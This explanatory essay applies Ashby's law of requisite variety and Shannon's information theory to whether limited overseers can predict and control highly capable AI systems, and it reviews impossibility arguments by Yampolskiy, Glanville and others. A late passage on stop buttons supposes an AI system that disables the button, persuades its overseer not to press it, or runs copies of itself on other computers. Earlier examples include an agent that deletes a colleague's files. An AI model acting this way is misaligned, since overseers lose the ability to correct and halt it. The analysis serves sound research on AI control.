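# Predicting and controlling AI systems whose internal methods are unbounded in variety

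## Methods, actions, outcomes and overseers

Predicting an AI system means saying in advance what it will do or what will result, and controlling it means ensuring that the results stay acceptable. Both look hard when the system is highly capable, because it can reach a result by more procedures than anyone could write down. Writers who conclude that nobody can oversee such a system often rely on cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things, and especially on its law of requisite variety, a theorem about how far a regulator can narrow the range of what happens. Others argue from the theory of computation, or from how little a finite set of tests can establish. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "behaviour", which can mean the procedure inside a machine, the signals it sends out or the effects of those signals, so an argument that holds for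 one meaning can fail for another.

### One sorted list, many programs

Two computer programs can sort the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 by different methods. One takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already sorted. The other splits the list in two, sorts each part and merges them.

Any computable function can be computed by infinitely many programs. ProofWiki's *Infinitely Many Programs for URM Computable Function* proves this for the unlimited register machine, an idealised computer with numbered storage slots. The proof starts with any program that computes the function and adds an instruction at the beginning that copies the first slot onto itself, which changes nothing. Once the program's internal jumps are shifted by one line so that they still land in the right place, the result is a new program that computes the same function. This step can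 be repeated without limit, and each repetition gives another program.

Nobody would care about the differences between these padded programs, so counting methods is a poor way to judge how hard a system is to oversee. But the card player's routine and the halving routine really are different procedures, and they still produce the same list.

A program's *method* is the procedure inside it. Its *action* is what it outputs, such as text, code, a chess move or a command to another machine. The *outcome* is the resulting state of the world. Different actions can produce the same outcome, just as different methods can produce the same action. For example, one program might sort a list in a file by writing out the whole sorted file in a single step, while another issues a long series of commands that each swap two entries. The final file is the same even though the programs' actions were different.

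### How finely to describe an outcome

Whether two outcomes are the same depends on which features we compare. On a million entries in random order, the card player's routine needs about 250 billion comparisons and the halving routine about 20 million, so their outcomes differ if the outcome includes when the answer arrives. The sorted files can also differ. When a program sorts customer records by surname, some methods keep all the Smiths in their original order and others scramble them, though both files are sorted by surname.

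The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated this choice as fundamental in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Every material object has infinitely many variables, so he argued that a "system" can only mean a list of variables that someone has chosen for a purpose. Whether the system is predictable depends on that list. A pendulum at ten degrees may be rising or falling, so its angle alone doesn't determine what it does next, but its angle and angular velocity together do. Sometimes we have to predict something less specific. The colour of the next throw on a roulette wheel is almost certainly unpredictable, but the probability of red, which Ashby also counts as a variable, stays at about a half.

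Ashby calls the number of distinguishable elements in a set its *variety*. Variety depends on the observer's ability to tell the elements apart as well as on the set itself. A semaphore signaller with two arms, each in one of eight positions, can make 64 signals. An observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36, even though the signaller is doing the same thing.

Because the number of possibilities grows fast, variety is often expressed as the base-2 logarithm of that number, in units called bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, a variety of about 21.8 bits. Sorting them leaves only one possible order, so the variety falls to zero bits, because the logarithm of one is zero.

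A coarse description makes prediction easier but can leave out something that matters. For example, "the task got done" may fairly summarize what an AI agent achieved but omit that the agent deleted a colleague's files along the way. The right level of detail still shows the differences people care about.

### Target sets and overseers

The *target set* is the set of acceptable outcomes. For a heated water bath in a laboratory, it might be every temperature between 36°C and 37°C. Ashby also gives the example of a mouse trying to escape a cat. Here the target set contains the many states in which an observer would say the mouse survived. The mouse's posture and temperature can vary across these states, and it may have two ears or one, but it can't be in four separate pieces.

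In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe all AI safety research as an attempt to build systems whose outcomes fall in some target set. They deliberately leave the set open. It could contain every outcome in which humanity is not extinct, or only those in which all humans live in perpetual utopia. It could also cover something much narrower, such as the system not lying to its operators. An overseer who can guarantee one of these may be unable to guarantee another.

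An *overseer* is anyone or anything meant to keep outcomes inside the target set. Cybernetics calls it a regulator. It can be a person, a committee, a piece of software or a physical object. A *disturbance* is anything that would change the outcome if the overseer did not respond, such as a cold draught over the water bath or a cold object dropped into it. When an overseer watches an AI system, the system's own actions are among the disturbances.

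### Predicting without controlling, and the reverse

Prediction and control are separate achievements. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the minute but cannot change them. A locked door keeps a prisoner in a room even if nobody can predict what the prisoner will do there.

Ashby compares two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell protects the soft tissue underneath from almost all the effects of a great variety of bites and blows, without any information about what is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely, anticipate each thrust and choose a parry that fits it. Both defences, if they work, keep the body's vital variables within their normal limits, but only the fencer has to predict the attack. Arguments that an overseer must follow everything a clever system does tend to assume that the overseer must work as the fencer does.

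There is an argument on the other side. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that prediction is the most fundamental problem in AI safety, because nobody can ensure that a system's outcomes fall in the target set without first predicting whether they will. This seems right if one takes it at the right level of detail. The jailer does rely on a prediction, namely that the door will hold against anything the prisoner can do to it, and that prediction can fail if the prisoner turns out to be a locksmith. What the jailer does not need is a forecast of the prisoner's movements. The two essayists grant as much themselves: safety does not require predicting every output of an AI system, which would defeat the purpose of having one. (Being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while confident of their result has a name of its own, Vingean uncertainty.)

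Ashby distinguishes "regulation", which is holding an outcome steady, from "control", which is deciding which outcome to hold. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and the person who sets the dial controls it. If a regulator is perfect, whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome. In discussions of AI, "control" usually covers both.

### Infinite, unbounded, or just too many

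The set of sorting programs is *infinite*. Each program is finite, but their lengths are *unbounded*, meaning that there is no upper limit on them. A system that could in principle use any of these programs has unbounded methods, though in any finite run it uses only finitely many.

Many sets that people call infinite are finite but too large to list in practice. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights. If each weight takes up 16 binary digits, it has 65,536 possible values. A toy network with a hundred weights has a finite number of possible settings, but that number is 482 digits long, and real networks have billions of weights. A system that can also write notes to itself, read them back, and write and run new programs has no fixed limit on the number of methods it can use as long as its storage can keep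 growing, though storage on any actual machine is finite.

These differences hardly matter to an overseer who hoped to work through the methods one by one, because that plan fails in every case. They matter a great deal for proofs, since some impossibility theorems need a truly infinite set of programs or inputs and do not carry over to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. "Infinite" also does not mean that anything can happen, because a function can send infinitely many inputs to one output. For example, all those programs return the same output when given the list 3, 1, 2.

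### Uncertainty in bits

Counting possibilities treats them all alike, while a real overseer usually thinks some likelier than others. The standard measure that takes account of this is entropy, from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is how unsure one is, on average, before learning the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.081 bits, because one can nearly always guess the outcome. Entropy equals variety in its logarithmic form when all the possibilities are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which has a variety of 2 bits and an entropy of 1¾ bits.

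Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a second person reports how it landed. *Mutual information* measures how much the listener learns about the coin from the report. It equals the uncertainty before the report minus the average uncertainty left after it. If the report is always right, the listener gains the full bit. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, a listener who hears "heads" can be 99 per cent sure the coin landed heads. That leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.919 bits.

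Each report carries less than 0.99 bits, even though 99 reports in 100 are right, because the listener does not know *which* reports are wrong. Shannon shows why the fraction of correct reports is the wrong measure. Suppose the second person ignores the coin and reports the toss of another one. Half the reports will be right by luck, so counting correct reports would give half a bit each, but the listener has learned nothing about the first coin. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

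| How often the report is wrong | Information per toss, in bits |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.919 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.531 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Always | 1 |

A monitor that is always wrong, as in the last row, is as informative as one that is always right, provided the listener knows to reverse its reports. The third row matters more in practice. On a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, a monitor that is right nine times in ten provides only a little more than half of the information needed to settle it.

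In the sorting example, suppose an overseer knows the input list and knows that the program sorts correctly, but doesn't know which sorting program is running. The outcome's entropy is zero, however large the method's entropy is. Once the circumstances are fixed, the outcome depends only on the method, so its entropy can't exceed the method's. Shannon proves a similar result for any finite-state device that turns one stream of symbols into another. The variety of methods therefore sets a maximum for the variety of outcomes but no minimum. The drawback is that the mutual information between method and outcome in the sorting example is also zero, so an overseer who studies the sorted list learns nothing about the program that produced it.

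### Why people ask this about AI

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce some measure of error on examples, and they keep whatever internal procedures result. Unlike a programmer who writes a sorting routine line by line and so knows its method, they did not write these procedures and cannot list them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this training puts no hard-coded goal into the system that an overseer could look up. The error measure is known, but in their view it is uninformative about what the system will do.

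In one thought experiment, developers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth, and it becomes good at this. When they release it into the world with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it has learned to prefer red ground. During training, this method had the same outcomes as the one the developers wanted.

Overseeing a trained system is harder than the sorting example suggests. Every program in that infinite set sorts every list correctly by definition, so the choice among them never affects the result. With a trained system, the overseer knows only that the method gave acceptable outcomes in the situations someone tested. Some of the methods that fit that record may produce different outcomes in the next situation.

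The question is which facts about a system's outcomes a limited overseer can know (predict) or secure (control) when no finite list covers the system's methods. A limited overseer has finite time, memory and attention, and a finite stock of responses. The answer may differ between facts. For example, an overseer might be able to guarantee that a system never sends a message outside the building, but not that everything it writes is true.

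## What the law of requisite variety says and proves

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum for the range of outcomes that an overseer with limited responses can achieve. Ashby published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956 and returned to it in a 1958 article. The law is a theorem about rectangular tables. In the book, he temporarily sets regulation aside and reaches the theorem by describing a two-player game.

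### Ashby's table

The players have this table in front of them.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The first player chooses a row. The second player, who knows that choice, picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. The second player can always get *a* by replying β to 1, α to 2 and γ to 3. With other replies, the same player can always get *b*, or always get *c*.

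When Ashby returns to regulation, the rows become disturbances and the columns become the overseer's responses. The table is the part of the world that the overseer has to take as given. A single row can stand for something complicated, as in one of his examples, where a railway signalman has several trains coming into his section at once. Each row is a pattern of arriving trains, and each column is a pattern of signals and points. The acceptable outcomes are the patterns of departing trains with no collision.

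Other tables are harder for the overseer, and so many arrangements are possible that Ashby thought little could be said about all of them. He therefore kept only the tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Under this *column condition*, if the overseer keeps giving one response, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome. The same outcome can still appear in different columns, as outcome a does above. Ashby left out the other tables because they make the game too easy, since the overseer can sometimes give one response to two different disturbances and get the same outcome both times.

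### The counting bound

Suppose a table meets the column condition and has m rows and n columns. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most n times in the table. The overseer's strategy picks one cell in each row, so at most n disturbances can lead to the same outcome. The m disturbances must therefore produce at least m/n different outcomes.

Ashby's proof goes down the table row by row. To keep getting the same outcome, the overseer has to choose a new column at each row, because no column contains the same outcome twice. After n rows there are no new columns left, so the next row must produce a second outcome.

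If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety, which people often shorten to "only variety can destroy variety". Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment. No new device or electronic circuit could overturn it, any more than a new material could let someone arrange three objects as the corners of a square.

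### Twelve disturbances and three responses

For example, a dial has twelve positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 11. The pointer starts at 0 and a disturbance moves it forward to position d. The overseer can then turn it back by r places, where r is 0, 4 or 8. The outcome is d − r modulo 12, so a pointer turned back past 0 continues from 11. The column condition holds because turning the pointer back by a fixed amount from different positions always gives different outcomes.

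Twelve disturbances divided by three responses gives four, so no strategy can leave fewer than four outcomes. This one leaves exactly four:

| Disturbance | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 8 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |

The disturbances have a variety of 3.585 bits and the responses 1.585 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. An overseer with only one response would leave all twelve outcomes possible, while one who could turn the pointer back by any number of places could return it to 0 every time.

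Whether four outcomes is good enough depends on the target set. If any position from 0 to 3 is acceptable, the overseer with three responses succeeds against all twelve disturbances. Even under the column condition, an overseer needs at least as much variety as the disturbances only when the target set contains a single outcome, though people often quote the law without that restriction. With four acceptable outcomes, the overseer needs at least a quarter as many responses as there are disturbances.

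### What counts is the information that reaches the response

The counting argument assumes that the overseer sees exactly which disturbance has occurred. Ashby gives a second proof that drops this assumption and uses Shannon's entropy instead. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, each with its own probabilities. H(E|R) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the response, and I(D;R) is the mutual information between disturbance and response. The result can be set out in one line:

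H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The first step holds because learning the response can't, on average, increase one's uncertainty about the outcome. The second step uses the column condition. Once the response is fixed, different disturbances give different outcomes, so someone who knows the response must be at least as unsure about the outcome as about the disturbance. The last step is the definition of mutual information.

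Ashby wrote the bound in a slightly different but equivalent form, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D). In *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, their search for a quantum version of the law, Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance.

The size of the repertoire matters only because it limits the mutual information. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the responses, and that entropy can't exceed the logarithm of their number, so an overseer with three responses can never use more than 1.585 bits. A large repertoire doesn't supply any information by itself. If an overseer picks at random from 1,024 responses, the repertoire is 10 bits but the mutual information is zero, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance was.

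Suppose the twelve disturbances on the dial are equally likely, and the overseer can no longer see the pointer. Instead, the overseer receives a report of which block of four it is in (0 to 3, 4 to 7 or 8 to 11) and gives the response that suits that block. A report that is always right conveys 1.585 bits, and the outcome keeps 2 bits of uncertainty, as before. Now suppose the report is right only 89.6 per cent of the time, and the errors fall equally on the two wrong blocks. It conveys 1 bit, so the outcome must keep at least 2.585 bits of uncertainty, and in this case it keeps exactly that much. The overseer has the same three responses and uses them equally often, but the pointer now ends up outside 0 to 3 about one time in ten.

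Adding responses would not get around this limit. Suppose the overseer has all twelve responses, but only a report that shows whether the pointer is in the lower or upper half of the dial. The report is always right, but it too conveys 1 bit. The overseer can do no better than leave the pointer alone when it is in the lower half and turn it back six places when it is in the upper half. That leaves six equally likely outcomes, or 2.585 bits. If the overseer could see the pointer's exact position, the same twelve responses would leave one outcome.

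The good regulator theorem, a separate result, concerns whether the overseer must contain a model of what it regulates. The law of requisite variety does not settle that question.

### The link to Shannon's tenth theorem

Ashby concludes that an overseer's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He connects this with the tenth theorem in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which is about correcting a message received through a noisy channel.

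The coin reports that are wrong one time in a hundred leave 0.081 bits of uncertainty per toss. Someone who sees both the coins and the reports could send corrections over a second channel. By the tenth theorem, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem* quotes, this channel must carry at least 0.081 bits per toss to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and with suitable coding 0.081 bits is enough.

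In Ashby's comparison, Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the overseer. The "message" is constancy, which has an entropy of zero. But Shannon's theorem also guarantees success once the correction channel is large enough, because the people at both ends can agree on any code. Ashby's overseer has to accept whatever outcome the table gives for each response, so the law can only show when success is impossible.

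In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. He can therefore receive only 576,000 of the ten million bits a day, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence he could not achieve it, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day.

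### Buffering, and what happens without the column condition

The column condition often fails in practice, and the bound can then disappear altogether. The table below describes a room with a window and a strong shutter.

| Disturbance | Shutter open | Shutter closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Wet floor | Room unchanged |
| Dust storm | Dirty carpet | Room unchanged |
| Thrown stone | Broken vase | Room unchanged |
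| Lost pigeon | Pigeon indoors | Room unchanged |

The owner can get a single outcome by keeping the shutter closed whatever the disturbance, although the counting bound would give at least two outcomes for four disturbances and two responses. The left-hand column meets Ashby's condition, but the right-hand column does not, because it contains the same outcome four times.

Ashby extended the theorem to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, one outcome can account for k times as many disturbances as before, and the bound becomes

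V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log₂ k

For the shutter, k is 4 and the bound is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 bits. Variety cannot be negative, so the bound rules nothing out. The last term, known as *buffering*, is the variety that the world blocks without any change of response, as the tortoise's shell does.

A coarser description of the outcome has the same effect. Suppose we count pointer positions 0 and 1 as one outcome, 2 and 3 as another, and so on. Each outcome then appears twice in every column, and the bound falls from four outcomes to two. The strategy in the earlier table reaches this bound with the same dial and responses.

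In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn use the buffering term to reject the popular version of the law, in which the overseer must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It copes with a complex environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. The example is loose because they don't tabulate the bacterium's disturbances and outcomes, but the algebra is enough to show that the popular version is false in general.

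Buffering and information can also work together. Engineers call a controller open-loop if it acts without observing the system, and closed-loop if it observes the system first. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that, for each bit of information it gathers, a closed-loop controller can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the best open-loop controller could. In the room example, closing the shutter in all weather is open-loop control, and observing the weather first would not improve the result.

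### Overseers that react only to errors

In Ashby's game the overseer learns the disturbance before replying, like a mouse that sees the cat and bolts for its hole. The thermostat in a water bath gets no warning that someone is about to put a cold flask into the water, so it can react only when the temperature starts to fall. Ashby calls this an *error-controlled* regulator and shows that it can't be perfect.

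If the response depends only on the outcome, anyone who knows the outcome can work out the response. By the column condition, the response and the outcome together identify the disturbance, so the outcome alone identifies it. Every disturbance must therefore have its own outcome, which on the dial means twelve outcomes. The overseer has not reduced the variety of outcomes, however many responses it has.

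Ashby also gives a less formal argument, using a thermostat that controls the temperature of a bath. The thermostat detects disturbances only through the bath's temperature. The steadier it holds that temperature, the less information the temperature carries about the disturbances. If the temperature were perfectly steady, the thermostat would have nothing to react to.

Thermostats work because a cold flask goes on cooling the water for some time, whereas the proof treats the disturbance and the response as a single move each. If the acceptable range is 36°C to 37°C, a drop from 36.8°C to 36.4°C is harmless but switches on the heater, which prevents a larger drop. Ashby gives a slower example from the body, which makes more red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen, whether from heart disease or a move to high altitude. Both cases depend on a period of mild trouble before the serious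 trouble. An overseer that works this way acts too late if the first error it can detect is already fatal.

### Necessary, not sufficient

An overseer that meets the bound can still fail. On the dial, suppose the acceptable positions are 0, 1, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are still four, so the overseer still meets the bound. But if the disturbance is 3, the three responses lead to 3, 11 and 7, none of which is acceptable.

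Sometimes no strategy reaches the bound. The table that Ashby uses to illustrate the law has nine rows and three columns, so the bound is three outcomes, but the best strategy leaves five.

The entropy form is also limited because it measures how much the outcome varies but not which outcome occurs. A water bath that stays at 80°C all day has zero outcome entropy but is useless if the target is 37°C. Girolami and colleagues make a similar point and suggest judging an overseer by both the reduction in entropy and a cost function suited to the task.

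The law sets a minimum on the variety of outcomes, so an overseer with more responses than there are disturbances can still fail to control the outcome. Suppose an overseer has twenty buttons, none of which is connected to the dial. That is more responses than there are disturbances, but the pointer still ends up in all twelve positions. *What is a Systems Approach?* (Ryan, 2008), a survey of systems thinking, reverses the inequality, which turns the minimum into a maximum, and wrongly infers that an overseer with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly.

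Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) point out in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* that enough variety lets a system respond differently to each condition but doesn't make the responses appropriate. They also show that a system can have enough variety in total even when its parts don't match those of its environment. In their example, two rooms that need heat at different times must have thermostats that can work independently. A single control with four settings that always heats both rooms equally has as many states as two separate on-off switches, but it can't warm one room and leave the other cold.

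For this reason, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam compare a system with its environment at every scale, from fine detail to large coordinated action. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate. Comparing them at every scale gives more ways to prove that an overseer will fail, but Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that no such comparison can prove that it will succeed.

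### How to count the disturbances

Applying the law requires deciding what counts as a separate disturbance. Ryan counts disturbances as one if the same response can counter them. He says in a footnote that the law depends heavily on this way of counting, and that it is the key assumption in any real application. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam similarly count two states of the environment as one if they don't call for different behaviour.

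This seems right, and it makes the law much less restrictive than it first appears. A shutter faces endlessly many kinds of stone, but under Ryan's rule they all count as one disturbance. However, to count disturbances this way, we need to know not only the environment but also the responses and which outcomes are acceptable, which is most of what we'd need to solve the problem directly.

One of Ashby's exercises shows how awkward counting disturbances can be. A butler is expecting one guest but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can manage because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so by Ryan's rule there are two disturbances, not three. If the cellar also had brandy, Mr C could also be grouped with Mrs B. The three guests can't be treated as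 one, because Mr A and Mrs B have no drink in common. The count is the smallest number of drinks that covers every guest, and finding it requires going through their tastes.

The general's ten million bits a day is the variety of everything the enemy divisions might do, and much of it may make no difference to him. If the same order would defeat thousands of slightly different manoeuvres, he needs far less intelligence than the exercise implies. But one small detail might also decide the battle. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the total without saying which differences matter. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises the examples of traditional cybernetics on similar grounds, because in them every action of the environment requires a unique reaction.

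Ashby's boldest application of the law, to Hitler's Germany, has the same gap. People commonly said that Hitler's control over Germany was total. Ashby wrote that, by the law, it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The theorem doesn't depend on experiment, so the test would be whether Germany fits the table, with every difference in what millions of people did calling for a different response from one man.

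## Whether unlimited methods defeat a limited overseer

The law of requisite variety seems to offer a quick proof that nobody can control a highly capable AI system:

1. The system can reach its results by an unbounded number of methods.
2. Each method is a disturbance that needs its own response from the overseer.
3. The overseer has finitely many responses.
4. Some methods therefore go unanswered, and their outcomes fall outside the target set.

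The conclusion follows from the premises, even without Ashby's theorem, since someone with ten keys can't open eleven locks if each lock needs a different key. Whether the argument is sound depends almost entirely on whether each method needs its own response.

The theorem helps to show what would have to be true for unlimited methods to defeat a limited overseer. Under the column condition, an overseer with n responses and k acceptable outcomes can cope with at most k × n disturbances, or 3 × 4 = 12 in the dial example. If k and n are finite and the number of disturbances is infinite, the overseer must fail. But if the target set is also infinite, the bound no longer shows that the overseer must fail. Ashby's mouse, for example, can end up in infinitely many different states and be alive in all of them.

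### Who argues this way, and how strongly

Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the law in a long survey of impossibility results from control theory, philosophy, economics and other fields. He had already made the general case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

In Yampolskiy's version, the AI system is the regulator and the world supplies the disturbances. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would face nearly infinite possibilities in the real world. To keep things safe, it would need enough variety of its own, so it would have to be able to create new knowledge. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system is not controllable, because limiting what it creates would remove the variety it needs.

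He says that AI can be made safer but never "100% safe", and that anything less is not enough when human extinction is possible. But he is writing about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He says that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between to future work. He also accepts that people could give up some of a system's capability for some control, and that the system could still be very beneficial with only limited risk.

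Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use a lower standard in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say nobody ever has absolute control, partly because no system has enough variety to counter everything its environment could do. By their standard, a delivery company can be in control of its deliveries even though a van sometimes breaks down.

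### Unbounded, or merely enormous

Some writers think that even a finite number of methods, if large enough, can defeat an overseer. Glanville (2000), in *The Value of being Unmanageable*, gives the example of a 20 by 20 array of lamps, each either on or off, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. Bremermann had estimated in 1962 that a gram of matter can process at most 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Ashby extended this to the whole universe and put the limit for anything material at 10¹⁰⁰. Glanville calls larger numbers "transcomputable". He argues that transcomputable systems are common, and that they are "unmanageable" because no overseer could have enough variety to match them.

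Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, reviews and rejects this argument. He points out that controlling a system doesn't require going through all its possible states. A lecturer with eight light switches has 256 combinations but will probably try about a dozen and settle for one that is good enough. Experts solve a Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, although going through every configuration at one turn per second would take about 100 times the age of the universe. The screen on which Fischer typed his paper had about five million pixels with 30 bits of colour each, so the number of pictures it could show has about 47 million digits, yet a portable computer controlled it 60 times a second.

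The lamps' 10¹²⁰ patterns amount to only 400 bits of variety, so 400 ordinary switches are enough to match them. The number of responses available to an overseer grows just as quickly. Someone who can type 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, has about 10¹⁴³ possible replies, more than the number of lamp patterns.

Fischer is right about the arithmetic, but his examples are easy cases because the lamps stay as the lecturer leaves them and each switch always controls the same lamp. An overseer of an AI system has to find out which of those 10¹⁴³ replies is right.

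A large shortfall can also remain when we measure variety in bits. Glanville borrows another example from a paper on classroom control, in which a teacher faces a class of pupils. In one version that Fischer describes, there are 30 pupils and each brain has a billion possible states, so the class has about 10²⁷⁰ possible states. That is about 900 bits, compared with the teacher's 30. The teacher would need thirty times as much variety, which is not astronomical but is still more than one person can reach. Fischer accepts that an individual may be unable to match even a small group of people. He also agrees with Glanville that we should not seek strict control over learning and design, but his reasons are ethical.

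So it matters little to the numbered argument whether the methods are infinite or only very numerous. An overseer with ten responses can't handle eleven disturbances if each needs a different response, but it may be able to handle infinitely many if the same response works for many of them.

Glanville also claims that the two sides must have exactly the same variety, because each controls the other. A thermostat's switch turns the boiler on and off, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off, and each has two states. This claim goes beyond what Ashby proved. On the dial, an overseer with all twelve responses can keep the pointer between 0 and 3 using only three of them, and the other nine do no harm.

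### Grouping methods by the response they need

For oversight, it is more useful to count the responses the overseer needs than the methods the system has. We call a set of responses *sufficient* if, for every disturbance, it contains a response that leads to an acceptable outcome. We define the requisite variety of the disturbances as the size of the smallest sufficient set. Ashby's butler was looking for this number when he tried to serve three possible guests with the fewest drinks.

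Suppose an AI system sorts lists for customers, and an overseer can release or withhold each list. The customers need correct lists, and a wrong list would harm them.

| Method | Release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Any method that gives a correct list | Acceptable | Unacceptable: the customer gets nothing |
| Any method that gives a wrong list | Unacceptable: the customer is misled | Acceptable |

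Each row contains infinitely many methods, but the requisite variety is two. The overseer can check the list without knowing how the system produced it, or even being able to sort. For a million entries, 999,999 comparisons between neighbours show whether they are in order, and counting how often each entry appears in the original and sorted lists shows whether any have been lost or added. The same check works for methods that nobody has invented yet.

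The column condition fails here because the table records only whether each outcome is acceptable, and "acceptable" appears infinitely many times in each column. Whether the outcome is acceptable is usually what we want to know when we ask about control. *The Control Problem* quotes a definition on which one system controls another if it can influence the other to reach a "desired subset of state space", which is the target set here. The definition does not require a separate response to each method.

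Counting every method also overstates the problem if the system will never use most of them. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. A heater that can warm a room in a blizzard has enough intrinsic variety, but if its owner has capped its power to save fuel, its effective variety may be too small. They argue that the law of requisite variety applies to effective variety.

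Chin and colleagues draw this distinction for the side trying to keep control, but it also matters for the source of the disturbances. Fischer gives the example of British traffic lights, whose three lamps could show eight combinations but normally show only four, so drivers have to learn only four signals. Similarly, an AI system that could sort a list by infinitely many methods may use only three in practice.

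However, effective variety is a prediction about which of its possible methods a system will use. Drivers can rely on the four signals because engineers built the lights to show only those. But an overseer who has seen a trained AI system use three methods may see it use a fourth on a new kind of task. An overseer who wants a guarantee has to allow for the system's intrinsic variety, which is everything it could do, or find something that prevents it from using other methods.

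### One response for every harmful method

Suppose the overseer has a stop button that halts the system before it acts. Whether the system was about to delete a database, bribe an official or do something nobody has thought of, pressing the button makes it do nothing. If the target set contains every outcome in which the system does no harm, this one response deals with infinitely many methods, much as the closed shutter dealt with every kind of stone, so the overseer doesn't need infinitely many responses.

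A real stop button may not work as well. Pressing it won't recall an email the system has already sent. If the system has started copies of itself on other computers, stopping the original leaves them running. The system might also disable the button or persuade the overseer not to press it.

Sometimes stopping a system is harmful, as it would be for an autopilot in the middle of a landing. Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of the murderer Theodore Kaczynski, which warns that people might come to depend on machines so much that turning them off would amount to suicide. Yampolskiy regards shut-off mechanisms, and other ways of limiting what a superintelligence can do, as temporary measures at best.

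Even a perfect stop button has a drawback, because a stopped system does no work. Suppose an AI system attempts 10,000 tasks, of which 100 would be harmful. A monitor that flags 95 per cent of the harmful tasks and 5 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful tasks and 495 harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful tasks that go ahead | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 100 | 0 |
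| Stop whatever the monitor flags | 5 | 495 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 9,900 |

Under the middle rule, about 84 per cent of the tasks the overseer stops are harmless. If no harmful task is acceptable, only the last rule is good enough, but that rule makes the system useless.

Glanville makes a similar complaint about the traditional classroom, where uniforms, rows of desks and a ban on talking reduced the pupils' variety to what one teacher could handle. He says this makes the class manageable but impoverishes it. Chin and colleagues describe the trade-off for a delivery company. Drivers who are free to do as they like can adapt to more situations, but they also have more ways to act against the company's interests, so the company rarely gives them unlimited discretion.

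An overseer may also have a stop button and not use it. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process that is too complex for them to follow. The person is overwhelmed and does nothing, so the process continues as if nobody were watching. Although this overseer could either stop the process or let it run, in practice they only let it run.

### How fast decisions arrive

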